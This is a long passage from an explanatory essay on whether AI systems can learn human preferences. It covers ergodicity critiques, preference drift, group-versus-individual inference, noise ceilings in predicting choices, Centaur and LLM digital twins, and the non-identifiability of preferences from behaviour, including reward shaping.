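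The definitions in the 2026 paper support the same conclusion. Landgrebe and Smith define ergodicity for "measure-preserving" systems, whose probabilities stay the same over time, so even a non-ergodic system is stationary under their definition. In their example, the particles in a bottle of water behave ergodically when the bottle is at rest and non-ergodically when someone heats or shakes it. But heating raises the particles' average speed, which makes the system non-stationary.

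Non-ergodicity can cause a distribution shift in one case, when developers learn from one person and apply the result to another. A model of a tea-lover will predict a coffee-lover's choices badly. Developers can fix this by collecting data from the coffee-lover, which is tedious but not mathematically impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith could drop the term "non-ergodicity" and argue directly that people and their circumstances keep changing. Read literally, their equation for the changed distribution means that the data in use include kinds of cases that never occurred in training. This claim about novelty goes well beyond non-ergodicity, and it is a more plausible objection to preference learning. How damaging it is depends on how much changes and how fast.

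### Learning from a single history

The tea example illustrates John von Neumann's ergodic decomposition theorem. Every stationary process is a mixture of ergodic ones, as if someone drew one of them at random at the start and let it run for ever. A single history carries information only about the process that was drawn.

Shalizi and Kontorovich argue that a learner should care about the future of the history that supplied the training data, not about "inaccessible alternative dynamical systems". They prove that if a certain number of observations is enough to learn any process in a class, the same number is enough to learn any mixture of those processes. In the tea town, then, having two kinds of people does not increase the number of mornings needed to learn someone's rate by counting.

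The theorem requires that the rules the learner chooses among not be too flexible. Formally, their VC dimension, the largest number of cases they can label in every possible way, must be finite. The influence of the past also has to fade at some guaranteed minimum rate, because an ergodic process can otherwise take arbitrarily long to settle down. If a man's moods last for years, it could take decades to learn his average mood, even though the process is ergodic. So ergodicity doesn't guarantee quick learning, and learning is possible eventually without it.

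The theorem also concerns long-run averages rather than the next choice. *Learning the ergodic decomposition* (2014) shows that knowing which ergodic process one is in is not always enough for prediction. For example, someone who alternates daily between tea and coffee has tea half the time, but predicting tomorrow's drink requires knowing today's.

### When preferences drift

All this assumes that people stay the same. Suppose instead that someone's probability of choosing tea can change by up to 0.001 with each answer, and that a system estimates it by averaging her last n answers. Those answers are on average about n/2 steps old, so the change in her probability can put the estimate off by up to about 0.0005n. Sampling error adds a standard deviation of up to 0.5/√n. Averaging more answers reduces the sampling error but increases the error that comes from using older answers.

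| Answers averaged | Error from drift, up to | Sampling error, up to | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 63 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 300 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.52 |

The sum is smallest near n = 63, at about 0.09. So the system can estimate that she chooses tea roughly 70% of the time, but this method can't reliably distinguish 70% from 75%, however many answers it uses. If the drift is ten times slower, the best window is about 290 answers and the error falls to about 0.04. Asking ten times as often has the same effect, provided that her tastes drift with time rather than with the number of questions and that her answers don't influence one another.

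*An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) gives the general result for learning under drift and mentions consumer preferences as an application. When the distribution changes by at most Δ per step, and the learner chooses among yes-or-no rules with VC dimension ν, the best achievable error is proportional to the cube root of νΔ, so halving the error requires drift that is eight times slower. Earlier methods reached this limit only when given the maximum drift in advance, which nobody knows in practice.

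Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm doesn't need that information. It starts with the most recent observation and keeps doubling the window until the last r observations and the last 2r disagree by more than sampling error. They prove that the resulting error is within a constant factor of the best window's error. The constant is large (their proof inflates the sampling error 21-fold), so the theorem is better evidence about how error grows with drift than about how large it would be for a particular person. The theorem also assumes that the observations are independent, which fails if people answer today's question to be consistent with yesterday's answer.

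Sudden change is worse. Suppose a doctor tells a tea-lover to cut down on caffeine, and her rate drops overnight from 0.8 to 0.2. An average of her last 63 answers is now wrong by 0.6, and the average will stay above 0.5 for about 31 more answers. A 10-answer window recovers after ten answers, but its sampling error is up to 0.16 even when nothing has changed. If the system has stopped collecting answers, changing the window won't help. How often people change like this and how fast they drift the rest of the time are empirical questions, which researchers have begun to study in moral choices and other areas.

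### When situations are new

A person's behaviour can change because her tastes have changed or because she has met a new situation. The drift bounds do not distinguish between these causes. Hanneke (2017), in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, studies only the second. He assumes a fixed rule that gives the right answer for each situation, and lets the situations arrive in any pattern. The learner sees some situations with their answers, then predicts the answers for later ones. It succeeds if, for every possible rule, its long-run average error shrinks to zero as the training data grow.

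Hanneke proves exactly when this is possible for a learner that gets no more answers after training. For any sequence of sets of situations, each inside the one before, that shrinks to nothing, the share of time that the process spends in those sets must shrink to zero. Roughly speaking, the process must not forever spend a fixed share of its time in new kinds of situation. Every stationary process satisfies this condition, ergodic or not, and so do many processes that are not stationary.

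Landgrebe and Smith could restate their thesis as the claim that human life fails Hanneke's condition. If one choice in ten always concerned something wholly unlike anything earlier, no learner could be sure of succeeding without fresh answers. But Hanneke demands success for every possible rule, so this would only mean that *some* rules defeat the learner. Suppose a man judges food entirely by how salty and how spicy it is. A learner that has worked this out can rank dishes from a cuisine that is new to both of them. Novelty is therefore much less of a problem when people judge new things by familiar features than when the relevant features are themselves new, as they may be with the birth of a first child.

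It also helps if someone supplies the right answer after each prediction. Hanneke left open whether a single method could then learn in every case where learning is possible at all. Blanchard (2022) proved in *Universal Online Learning* that a variant of nearest-neighbour prediction can. It finds the most similar past situation and repeats its answer. *Contextual Bandits and Optimistically Universal Learning* (2023) reports that later work extended this result to noisy answers and even to answers that an adversary picks. But in that setting success means doing as well, in the long run, as the best *fixed* rule, which may be a poor standard for someone whose tastes keep changing.

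These results set no limit on how long learning may take. A method might be certain to learn someone's preferences eventually and still need several lifetimes. Hanneke also proves that no statistical test can reliably determine from the data whether a process allows learning of this kind. So neither developers nor critics can use someone's record to establish whether her future will be learnable in this sense.

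### From groups to individuals

In psychology, the argument about ergodicity concerns a different inference, from groups to individuals. Peter Molenaar introduced the concept to the field, and in a 2004 manifesto he complained that psychologists study differences between people and neglect the processes within each person. "What is lacking is the scientific study of the individual," he wrote, as quoted by Hamaker and Schuurman. In a well-known example, faster typists in a group make fewer mistakes because they are more experienced, but any one typist makes more mistakes when she speeds up. Advising her to type faster, based on the group pattern, would therefore increase her mistakes.

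Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, measured how much group-level results differ from individual-level results in six existing data sets. In one of them, 78 people, 43 of whom had an anxiety disorder or depression, rated their feelings from 0 to 100 four times a day for 30 days. The researchers arranged the ratings in a grid, with a column for each person and a row for each occasion, so that they could calculate a correlation within one person (down a column) or between people (along a row).

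Averages agreed well, with no significant difference for 14 of the 15 variables across the six data sets. Correlations agreed less often. Depressed mood and loss of pleasure had an average correlation of 0.75 between people but only 0.47 within them. For fear and avoidance, the figures were 0.46 and 0.23. *Person, Population, Mechanism* notes that this second correlation was negative for a few people, who seemed to avoid things less when they were more afraid.

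Fisher and colleagues also stress that estimates varied far more among individuals than among groups, but some of this contrast comes from the method. Each row contains the same 78 people, so the rows should be fairly similar. For depressed mood, the "group" standard deviation is under 3 points out of 100. This is implausibly small for the spread among 78 people, over half of them ill, and seems to be the spread of the row averages. The differences between people's correlations are harder to dismiss. With about 130 ratings per person, chance alone would give the correlations between mood and loss of pleasure a standard deviation of about 0.07, but the actual figure was 0.23.

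Adolf and Fried, in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, replied that researchers can still draw conclusions about individuals from a non-ergodic process if they allow for what makes people differ or change. In the typing example, this might mean comparing only people with equal experience. Randomised trials partly do this by design, since random assignment balances the differences between patients and lets doctors estimate a drug's effect on the average person. By contrast, *Statistics is not measurement* holds that variation between people is uninformative about variation within them. That seems too strong. In the tea town, the odds of 256 to 1 after ten mornings relied on a fact about the group, that the town contains two kinds of drinker in equal numbers.

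Moral judgements are closer to the data developers use to train reward models. In *Psychology Is a Property of Persons, Not Averages or Distributions*, McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023) reanalysed ten published studies, half of them on moral judgement, and counted how many participants showed the pattern each study reported for "people". The proportions ranged from 3% to 50%. In one of McManus and Young's earlier experiments, participants on average thought better of someone who helped a stranger than of someone who helped a relative, but thought worse of someone who helped a stranger *instead of* a relative. Only 31% of participants fitted that pattern.

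McManus and colleagues deliberately looked for such cases, so their figures do not show how common the problem is. They also counted a participant as fitting a pattern only if the participant matched every part of it, which is harder than matching one comparison. In the experiment about strangers and relatives, the reported pattern was still by far the most common, since the next most common fitted only about 13% of participants. The group result would therefore be the best guess about a new person's view, although it would be wrong more often than not.

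Reinforcement learning from human feedback avoids one version of this problem because the same person sees both of the answers she compares. McManus and colleagues describe an experiment by Michael Birnbaum in which one group of people rated how large 9 is and a separate group rated 221. Nobody who saw both numbers would call 9 larger, but it got the higher rating, apparently because the two numbers brought different comparisons to mind.

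Pooling many people's comparisons into one reward model is still risky. In the tea town, a Bradley–Terry model would give tea and coffee equal scores and predict a 50% chance of tea for everyone, and data from another million residents would not improve that prediction. If 60% were tea-lovers, the overall share of tea would be 56%, and tea would score slightly higher. An assistant that always chose the higher-scoring option would serve tea to everybody, including the 40% who want coffee four mornings out of five.

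Developers cannot tell from pooled scores whether people differ from one another or each person wavers, but they can if each person answers twice and they record who gave which answer. In a town where everyone tossed a coin each morning, 50% of people would give the same answer twice, compared with 68% in the divided town (0.8² + 0.2²).

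## How well can human choices be predicted?

Asking people the same question twice also helps estimate how predictable their answers could be at best. Some of the variation in their answers follows no pattern anyone can find, so no model can predict it. The best score any model could reach given this randomness is called the noise ceiling. A score is hard to interpret without an estimate of this ceiling, because 80% accuracy could be poor on one task and the best possible on another.

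### Estimating the ceiling

The tea-lover from earlier has tea with a probability of 0.8 each morning and coffee otherwise. The best guess is tea every time, which is right on 80% of mornings. Researchers often score probabilities instead of guesses, using the same logarithmic loss as for reward models. A model that gives tea a probability of 80% every morning has an average loss of 0.50, compared with 0.69 for one that gives it 50%.

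No one can get below 0.50 on average without knowing more about her. But if she has coffee after bad nights and tea after good ones, someone who knew how she had slept could predict every cup. A noise ceiling therefore depends on what data we have about a person, and doesn't measure how inherently random her choices are.

Researchers often estimate the ceiling on prediction accuracy by asking people to choose again, but a model could in principle predict a person's choice better than her own previous choice does. Like everyone in the divided tea town, the tea-lover makes the same choice on two mornings 68% of the time. An ideal model would predict her choice correctly 80% of the time. Her consistency is lower because both of her choices contain noise, while the model's guess does not.

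Another way is to train a very flexible model on a lot of data and see how well it predicts choices. This shows only that the ceiling is at least that high, because someone may later find a better model. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues took this approach to risky choice in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021). Their participants chose between two gambles, such as a sure $20 and a coin toss for $50. The paper's analysis covers 9,831 of these problems, over 30 times as many as in the largest earlier data set, though people often describe this one, choices13k, as having about 13,000.

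For each theory of choice, a neural network found the version that fitted best. The researchers then checked how often it predicted which gamble most participants would choose in problems it had not been fitted to:

| Theory | What it assumes | Majority choice predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | People weight the subjective value of each payoff by its probability | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | People also distort the probabilities | 82.3% |
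| Mixture of theories | People switch between two ways of valuing payoffs and two ways of weighting probabilities, depending on the pair | 84.2% |
| Unconstrained network | Almost nothing | 84.8% |

The unconstrained network provides the estimate of near-optimal prediction. Expected utility, an idea almost 300 years old, achieves about 90% of the network's improvement over random guessing. Very simple mathematics therefore captures most of what anyone has managed to predict about this kind of choice. The biggest single improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the alternative. The Bradley–Terry model does not allow for this, because it gives each option a score that is independent of the alternative.

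A later paper, *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, found that participants' choices in the data were skewed towards fifty-fifty even when one gamble was plainly worse than the other. The paper attributes this to extra noise in their decisions. Careless clicking would have the same effect. A ceiling on predictive accuracy estimated from such data applies to those participants in that setting, and it might be higher for people who were paying more attention.

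### Centaur

Peterson's network predicts only choices between gambles. Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), predicts choices in a much wider range of experiments. They built it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out in ordinary language. Psych-101 contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. Some chose between slot machines with unknown payouts, for example, and others worked out the rule for sorting shapes into categories.

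The main test used the 10% of participants the researchers had left out of training. Centaur assigns a probability to each possible next choice, given the instructions and everything that has happened to the participant so far. Binz and colleagues compared it with the original Llama and with 14 established models, most from psychology and each suited to a particular kind of task. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. The researchers then tested it on experiments that differed more and more from its training data.

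| Test | Centaur's loss | Llama's loss | Specialised model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine task with a third machine | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

A loss of 0.56 corresponds to giving people's actual choices a typical probability of 57%. A loss of 0.44 corresponds to 64%, which is a real improvement but still far from perfect prediction.

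The specialised models were also at a disadvantage. Binz and colleagues fitted each one with a single set of parameters for everybody, so it could not adjust to an unusually cautious participant, whereas Centaur could infer her caution from her earlier choices. In the test with three slot machines, the specialised model kept its settings from a task with two and did little better than random guessing, which would give a loss of 1.10. That row of the table mostly shows how poorly narrow models predict choices in tasks they were not fitted to.

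### Is it predicting for the right reasons?

Many cognitive scientists object that Centaur explains nothing. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, call it a step towards a "unified model of behavior sans cognition". They argue that a theory of the mind should rule some things out, such as memories that become easier to recall as time passes. But developers could train Centaur to fit made-up data showing that pattern just as well as it fits real data.

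Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, found that other language models came close to Centaur's fit on a well-known learning task. These models had no training on the task and were given only information about its structure. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a model works as the mind does. This matters little for predicting choices, but more for learning what people wanted when they chose.

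A more damaging charge is that Centaur pays no attention to the task and merely continues the pattern in a person's earlier key presses. Critics reported that most of its accuracy survived when they removed the instructions, or cut the prompt down to the choice history. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, point out that these tests covered only four experiments each. They trained smaller models on the same data and removed information step by step in 27 experiments, measuring how much of a model's advantage over guessing was left:

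| What the model receives | Advantage over guessing that remains |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 100% |
| Transcript without the instructions | 84% |
| Stimuli and feedback replaced by placeholders such as "a shape" | −12% |
| Choice history only | −26% |

Masking the stimuli and feedback accounts for 75.7% of the fall from 100% to −26%, so these models evidently rely on what participants saw and were told, not just on their earlier choices. Choice history helped the models a lot in two tasks that the critics examined, but on average it did not help across the 27 tasks.

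The negative figures mean that the models did worse than guessing, which suggests that models trained on full transcripts perform poorly on stripped ones. A model trained on choice histories alone might do better. The experiment therefore shows which information these models use, but not how much could be learned from a person's past choices.

Oh and Gobet also shuffled the earlier trials. Shuffling barely changed the predictions in a task where people picked the odd one out of three objects and the order of the trials carried no information. It did change them in a task where each offer depended on the participant's previous answer. A model that only continued sequences would not be expected to show this difference.

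### From familiar tasks to new ones

The same researchers trained 14 models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters to find out how large such a model has to be. Size hardly mattered for new participants in familiar experiments. The eight most comparable models had average losses between 0.509 and 0.537, and a reproduction of Centaur scored 0.524. With suitable training settings, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match that reproduction.

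Each doubling of the training data also helped less than the one before. Models near a noise ceiling should behave this way, though Oh and Gobet acknowledge that the limit may come from the training method instead.

On 18 experiments from outside the training data, the losses of the same eight models ranged from 0.788 to 1.033. The larger models did better, with no sign of levelling off. All 14 models trained on psychology experiments had beaten the best large language model without such training on familiar experiments, but only three did so on the new ones.

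*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), by Binz, Akata and colleagues, offers more encouraging evidence. It introduces Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101 with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. On tasks outside its training data, Centaur predicted people's responses better than it had before its extra training, by 0.28 standard deviations on average. The gain is modest but shows some transfer.

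Their main finding is that post-training made models worse at predicting people in almost every comparison. Post-training is the stage that turns a raw language model, which only continues text, into a useful assistant. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for training to follow instructions and 0.14 for training to reason. But within the Qwen family of models, the effect of instruction training grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. One likely reason is that developers train assistants to give correct answers, and people often give wrong ones.

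Some developers use an off-the-shelf assistant instead of human labellers. The finding gives them a reason to check its labels against those of real people, although most psychology experiments are quite different from judging a chatbot's answers.

### Predicting a particular person

Centaur has information about a participant only from the current session. An assistant that books Anna's holidays must account for how she differs from other people, and it may have years of her records to learn from. Researchers have tested this approach with digital twins, which are language models that receive a detailed record of one real person and then answer new questions as that person would.

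For the Twin-2K-500 data set, Toubia and colleagues asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions over four surveys, the last of which repeated some earlier questions. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) report in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that LLM digital twins of the participants reached an accuracy of 71.7%. Accuracy here means closeness on the answer scale, so a twin that answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the person answered 5 scores 83%. Participants reproduced their own earlier answers with an accuracy of about 82%. Dividing the twins' accuracy by the participants' gives a normalised accuracy of about 88%.

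Park and colleagues built twins of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports the twins' scores, normalised by how consistently each participant repeated their own answers two weeks later. Twins built from both interviews and survey data scored 0.86 on questions from a large social survey, but 0.66 on economic games, in which people make decisions about money. Twins given only demographic facts scored 0.74 on the survey questions.

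### How much of this is just the average?

A model can get high scores of this kind by predicting how people answer in general. If almost everyone rates the importance of honesty at 6 or 7 out of 7, a model that always predicts 6 will be very accurate without using any information about the individual.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested for this with a simple rule, which predicts that each person will give the average of other people's answers to the same question. They reconstructed the Twin-2K-500 evaluation, with slightly different figures for the twins:

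| Prediction | Accuracy | Share of retest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own earlier answer | 81.6% | 100% |
| The average of other people's answers | 75.6% | 92.6% |
| The digital twin | 72.7% | 89.0% |

The average of other people's answers beat the language model in all four data sets that Ahn and colleagues examined. The comparison is a little unfair, because the average is available only if other people have already answered the question, and the twins didn't have those answers. Even so, we can't conclude from a score of 89% that a twin has captured an individual when a rule that ignores the individual scores higher. Ahn and colleagues did not run this check on Park's twins, but the rise in those twins' scores from 0.74 to 0.86 suggests that the interviews and surveys did contribute something personal.

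To isolate how individuals differ, the researchers subtracted each question's average from everyone's answers, leaving each person's departure from that average. The Twin-2K-500 twins explained 5.3% of the variance in these departures, and the figures for the other three data sets ranged from 1.8% to 10.8%.

Random answering explains only part of this failure. Across the repeated questions, 61.2% of the variance was stable over about four weeks, so the twins achieved less than a tenth of what was possible. Most of the stable variance (54.8 of the 61.2 points) was specific to particular questions, and little came from a general tendency to answer high or low. For example, a woman may like olives more than most people do and also be stricter about lying, but knowing one would not help predict the other. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of this question-specific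 variance, compared with about 10% for the person's twin.

People are thus fairly predictable on questions they have already answered, at least over a few weeks. Whether this also holds for moral choices is a separate question. The twins mostly fail to use information about a person on one topic to predict their answers on another.

Part of the shortfall is due to the language models. A plain regression that used the same records, along with other people's answers to the question, explained 15.4% of the departures, almost three times as much as the twins did. The twins' performance also varied by topic. They recovered 13.4 points of the question-specific variance on questions about support for policies, but only 0.4 on the rest. Perhaps a person's political views are more closely related to each other than their tastes and biases are, or perhaps the records contain more information relevant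 to political views.

Results improve when the new questions resemble the old ones. Kinzinger and Hartmann made twins of 500 participants in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running survey on subjects such as work, family and consumption, and tested them on 183 questions they had withheld. They measured whether people who gave higher answers to a question had twins who did too. The best version had a correlation of 0.59.

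When Peng and colleagues used the Twin-2K-500 records to predict answers in 19 new studies, the average correlation was about 0.20. Much of the gap is probably because a question from the same survey is likely to resemble questions a twin already has answers to. The two projects also differ in other ways, including the language models they used.

Twins can reproduce a well-known experimental effect on average without predicting how each person will respond. In framing experiments, people choose differently depending on whether the same outcomes are presented as gains or as losses. Wang and colleagues found a shift of 0.76 standard deviations among people and 0.94 among their twins. But within each version of the question, the correlation between people and their own twins was 0.003. The median correlation across the experiments they examined was 0.028.

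Twins also sometimes get the average wrong. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) describes a scenario in which roughly 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine. Only 0.2% to 9.4% of the twins refused, depending on which of five language models was used. The best model reproduced 11 of 16 well-known effects that Toubia's participants had shown, and the worst reproduced five. The twins erred mainly by being too rational, as one would expect if post-training teaches models to give correct answers.

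More training on human answers has not solved the problem so far. Ahn and colleagues tested a model that other researchers had trained on 170 social science experiments. It explained 7.6% of people's departures from the average in those experiments but only 0.7% in 40 others, where an ordinary GPT-4o-mini explained 1.8%.

These results don't necessarily conflict with Centaur's gains on new tasks, because the two tests measure different things. Centaur's loss falls whenever it predicts typical behaviour better, and it can also draw on the participant's earlier choices in the same task. With the average subtracted, predicting typical behaviour doesn't improve the twins' scores, and the twins had no earlier answers to the same question.

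### Predicting the course of a life

The Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, tested prediction over several years. It used a study that had followed thousands of American children from birth. The organisers gave 160 teams of researchers almost 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years up to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, material hardship and eviction.

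The best models explained about 20% of the variance in grades and hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. Explaining 20% of the variance makes the typical error only about 11% smaller than predicting the average for everyone. A simple regression with four predictors did almost as well as the best models.

Lundberg, Salganik and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why prediction had been so hard. In a 2024 paper, they explained that some of the error comes from having too few cases to learn the pattern, and that more data of the same kind would reduce it. The rest would remain however many families took part, because the data omit things that matter or because events after the last survey affect the outcome. They concluded that researchers should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable, even with complex algorithms and large data sets.

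Richer records can improve predictions of some outcomes. Savcisens and colleagues trained a model called life2vec on Danish registers covering millions of people. It was better than life tables and other machine-learning methods at predicting which people between 35 and 65 would die within four years.

Nobody can live the same years twice, so researchers can't use a retest to find the limit on how accurately life outcomes can be predicted. A poor score could mean that the outcomes depend largely on chance, or that the surveys asked the wrong questions. It is also weak evidence about preferences, because whether a family loses its home depends on landlords, employers and illness as well as on the family's choices. The family may have wanted to stay all along, and that preference could be easy to learn even if no one could have predicted the eviction.

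### Why transfer matters most

The evidence suggests that human behaviour can be at least partly modelled mathematically. Models predict well what people in general will do in a familiar kind of task, and fairly well what one person will say about something she has been asked before. They are much worse at predicting how a particular person will respond to something new. Landgrebe and Smith would expect this weakness, but they would not expect it to keep shrinking as models get larger, as it did in Oh and Gobet's tests.

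Unfortunately, preference learning depends on the hard part, which is predicting choices between new options. Developers need a reward model to score new answers, not just the ones labellers have already compared. Reinforcement learning then steers a language model towards whatever scores highest, which may be unlike anything in the data. Likewise, Anna's assistant is useful only if it can judge hotels she has never seen.

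High accuracy on comparisons that developers set aside at random from the same data is therefore not very reassuring, because it only shows how a model does on similar comparisons. A better test would leave out whole kinds of task or situation, as Oh and Gobet did with their 18 new experiments. Data for testing predictions about individuals in this way are scarce. Neither Psych-101 nor Psych-201 links the same person's choices across experiments, so neither can show how well someone's choices in one situation predict her choices in another.

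## Does predicting behaviour reveal the preferences behind it?

Landgrebe and Smith doubt that anyone could build a system that knew exactly what Anna would do in every situation she could ever face. A separate objection to preference learning is that even if someone built one, it would still have to work out what she wants, because perfect predictions of her behaviour would not settle what her preferences are.

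*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) gives the standard version of this objection. It assumes that an observer already knows what a person does in every situation (her policy), so the observer would learn nothing from watching her further.

### The planner and the reward function

Mindermann and Armstrong treat a person's behaviour as the joint product of her reward function, R, and her planner, p, neither of which anyone can observe directly. The planner is the process that turns the reward function into behaviour, including any biases and mistakes. This gives p(R) = π, where π is her policy. Inferring her preferences means working back from π to R, but many combinations of p and R give the same π.

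Two drinks are enough to show the problem. Anna always takes tea over coffee, and at least three explanations fit her behaviour perfectly:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Predicted choice | What to serve her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the drink with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea | Tea |
| Takes the drink with the lowest reward | 0 | 1 | Tea | Coffee |
| Takes tea out of habit, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Tea | Either |

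Someone who reliably picked what she liked least would be very odd, but people do sometimes seem to act against their preferences. Many smokers, for example, say they wish they didn't smoke. A reader's comment under *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a short post by Armstrong, describes two conclusions an AI system might draw from behaviour. One is that a daily coffee drinker doesn't really want coffee and drinks it because of some weakness. The other is that people want heroin, since those who try it act as if they do, and that everyone who abstains is making a mistake. Either conclusion can fit what people do, given a suitable account of human error.

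Mindermann and Armstrong prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function.

In the tea example, suppose Anna may prefer tea, prefer coffee or be indifferent. A planner specifies a drink for each of these three cases, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 planners and 24 pairs of planner and reward function. Her choice of tea rules out 12 pairs, but four planners remain for each of the three reward functions. An observer who began by thinking all 24 pairs equally likely could now predict every drink she takes, but would know no more about her preferences than before.

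A host who wants to play safe can't do well either. Anna loses a point if she likes coffee and the host serves tea, or if she likes tea and the host serves coffee. If the host tosses a coin, she loses half a point on average, whichever she likes. Mindermann and Armstrong use a theorem from Everitt and colleagues to show more generally that, whatever a system does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss. This result concerns the worst case and doesn't show that such a loss is likely. To judge how likely it is, the observer needs some reason to favour one explanation over another.

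### Why simplicity does not settle it

Simplicity seems to provide such a reason. Scientists face a similar problem, since any set of data fits countless theories, and they deal with it partly by preferring simple theories to complicated ones (Occam's razor). Mindermann and Armstrong's main result is that this preference does not single out the true planner and reward function. They measure the complexity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The idea of the proof is as follows:

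1. Take any planner and reward function that together produce Anna's behaviour. A short extra instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", turns the program for this pair into a program for the behaviour. So no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. A few extra lines also turn a program for the behaviour into a complete but useless explanation. One such explanation combines a planner that always produces the behaviour with a reward of zero for everything. Another has a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and a reward of 1 for whatever Anna would do and 0 for anything else. Reversing both parts of that explanation gives one more.
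3. The useless explanations are therefore close to the simplest possible. If the conversions add at most 100 bits of code, no explanation of her behaviour can be more than 100 bits shorter than these.
4. Reversing both parts of the *true* explanation likewise gives one of nearly the same length, in which Anna has exactly the opposite preferences.

The proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which the conversions are short. Someone could design a language where the single character 0 stands for the true explanation and every other explanation is enormously long. Mindermann and Armstrong acknowledge that "reasonable" has no settled definition.

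An explanation that is "close to the simplest" may also be much less probable than the simplest one. The usual way to turn simplicity into probability halves a theory's probability for each extra bit, so a theory that is 10 bits longer starts out about a thousand times less likely. A peer reviewer of the draft complained that the constant in the theorem might be large and asked for an upper bound. This concern applies least to the reversed explanation. "Take the highest" is about as long as "take the lowest", and "tea is better" is about as long as "coffee is better", so there is no reason to expect the true version to be shorter.

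The useless explanations beat the true one only if the true one is also longer, which Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture it is. Their main argument is that a true account of Anna's preferences has to include which of her actions are mistakes and how bad each one is. For example, Ariely and colleagues found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A true account of a buyer's preferences would have to include how much of her offer for a box of chocolates came from the digits, and why the effect was weaker for wine. The useless explanations need no such detail, because Anna never makes a mistake in two of them and every action she takes is a mistake in the third.

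This argument has a gap. A true account of Anna's preferences would be long, but so would any description of her behaviour, because that behaviour comes from a human brain. If her brain contains something like goals and a process for pursuing them, the shortest way to describe what she does might be to describe those goals and that process. Mindermann and Armstrong can answer that a program needs a list of her mistakes to judge her behaviour but not to reproduce it, so the list is extra information. The reviewer had called an earlier version of the assumption strong and unjustified, but found their explanation convincing. The assumption is plausible, but nobody has proved it.

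Other measures of simplicity do no better. An appendix to the paper considers requiring programs to be fast as well as short, but the explanation from habit passes this test easily because it runs as fast as the behaviour itself. Another proposal requires the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes the three useless explanations, but someone could divide Anna's life into two kinds of situation and use a different useless explanation for each.

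The same puzzle arises in physics. Armstrong imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish this theory from Einstein's, but that does little harm, because an engineer would get the same predictions from either. Two theories of a person's preferences, however, can make identical predictions and still imply that we should do opposite things, as Anna's host found.

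### When the planner is known

Preference-learning methods avoid most of this problem by assuming a planner. Standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and the Bradley–Terry model both assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones, which rules out a person who picks what she likes least. This assumption may also be wrong in subtler ways, and those errors can carry over into the inferred preferences. Even with the right planner, more than one reward function will fit the behaviour.

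Some of the remaining ambiguity is trivial, since adding 5 to every reward or doubling them all leaves the ranking of the options unchanged. A reward function that gives everything the same value is more of a problem. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it makes every possible behaviour optimal, so it fits any record of what a person did.

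The most important case is reward shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues analysed in 1999. Let s be the present situation, s′ the next one and γ the discount factor. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each situation. Then the reward functions R and

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

lead to the same optimal behaviour. The reason is that the extra terms cancel over time. Arriving in a situation earns a bonus of γΦ(s′), and leaving it one step later costs Φ(s′), which discounting shrinks to γΦ(s′). All that remains is −Φ of the starting situation, and Anna can't change where she started.

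Suppose that Anna can go to work by train, which stops at her office, or by bus, which leaves her with a walk. With a discount factor of 0.9 and Φ = 10 for being at the bus stop near her office, two very different accounts of her tastes are equivalent:

| | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
| Train ride | 2 | 2 |
| Bus ride | 1 | 10 |
| Walk from the bus stop | 0 | −10 |
| Total by train | 2 | 2 |
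| Total by bus | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | 10 + 0.9 × (−10) = 1 |

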